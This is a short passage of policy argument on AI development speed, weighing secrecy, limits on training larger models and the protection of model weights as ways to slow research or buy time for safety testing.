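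This would be a good argument for slowing down, but secrecy is a poor way to do it. Compartmentalization slows safety research along with everything else and makes it harder for colleagues to spot a dangerous result. It also does nothing to slow foreign labs. A direct limit on training larger models would avoid the first two problems, but it would slow foreign labs only if other countries agreed to it.

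Security can still help a lab that wants to slow down for its own reasons. A lab with a six-month lead could spend three months testing a model and stay ahead, as long as nobody stole the model in the meantime. People who want slower AI development therefore have reason to support strong protection for model weights, even if the protection itself hardly delays research.
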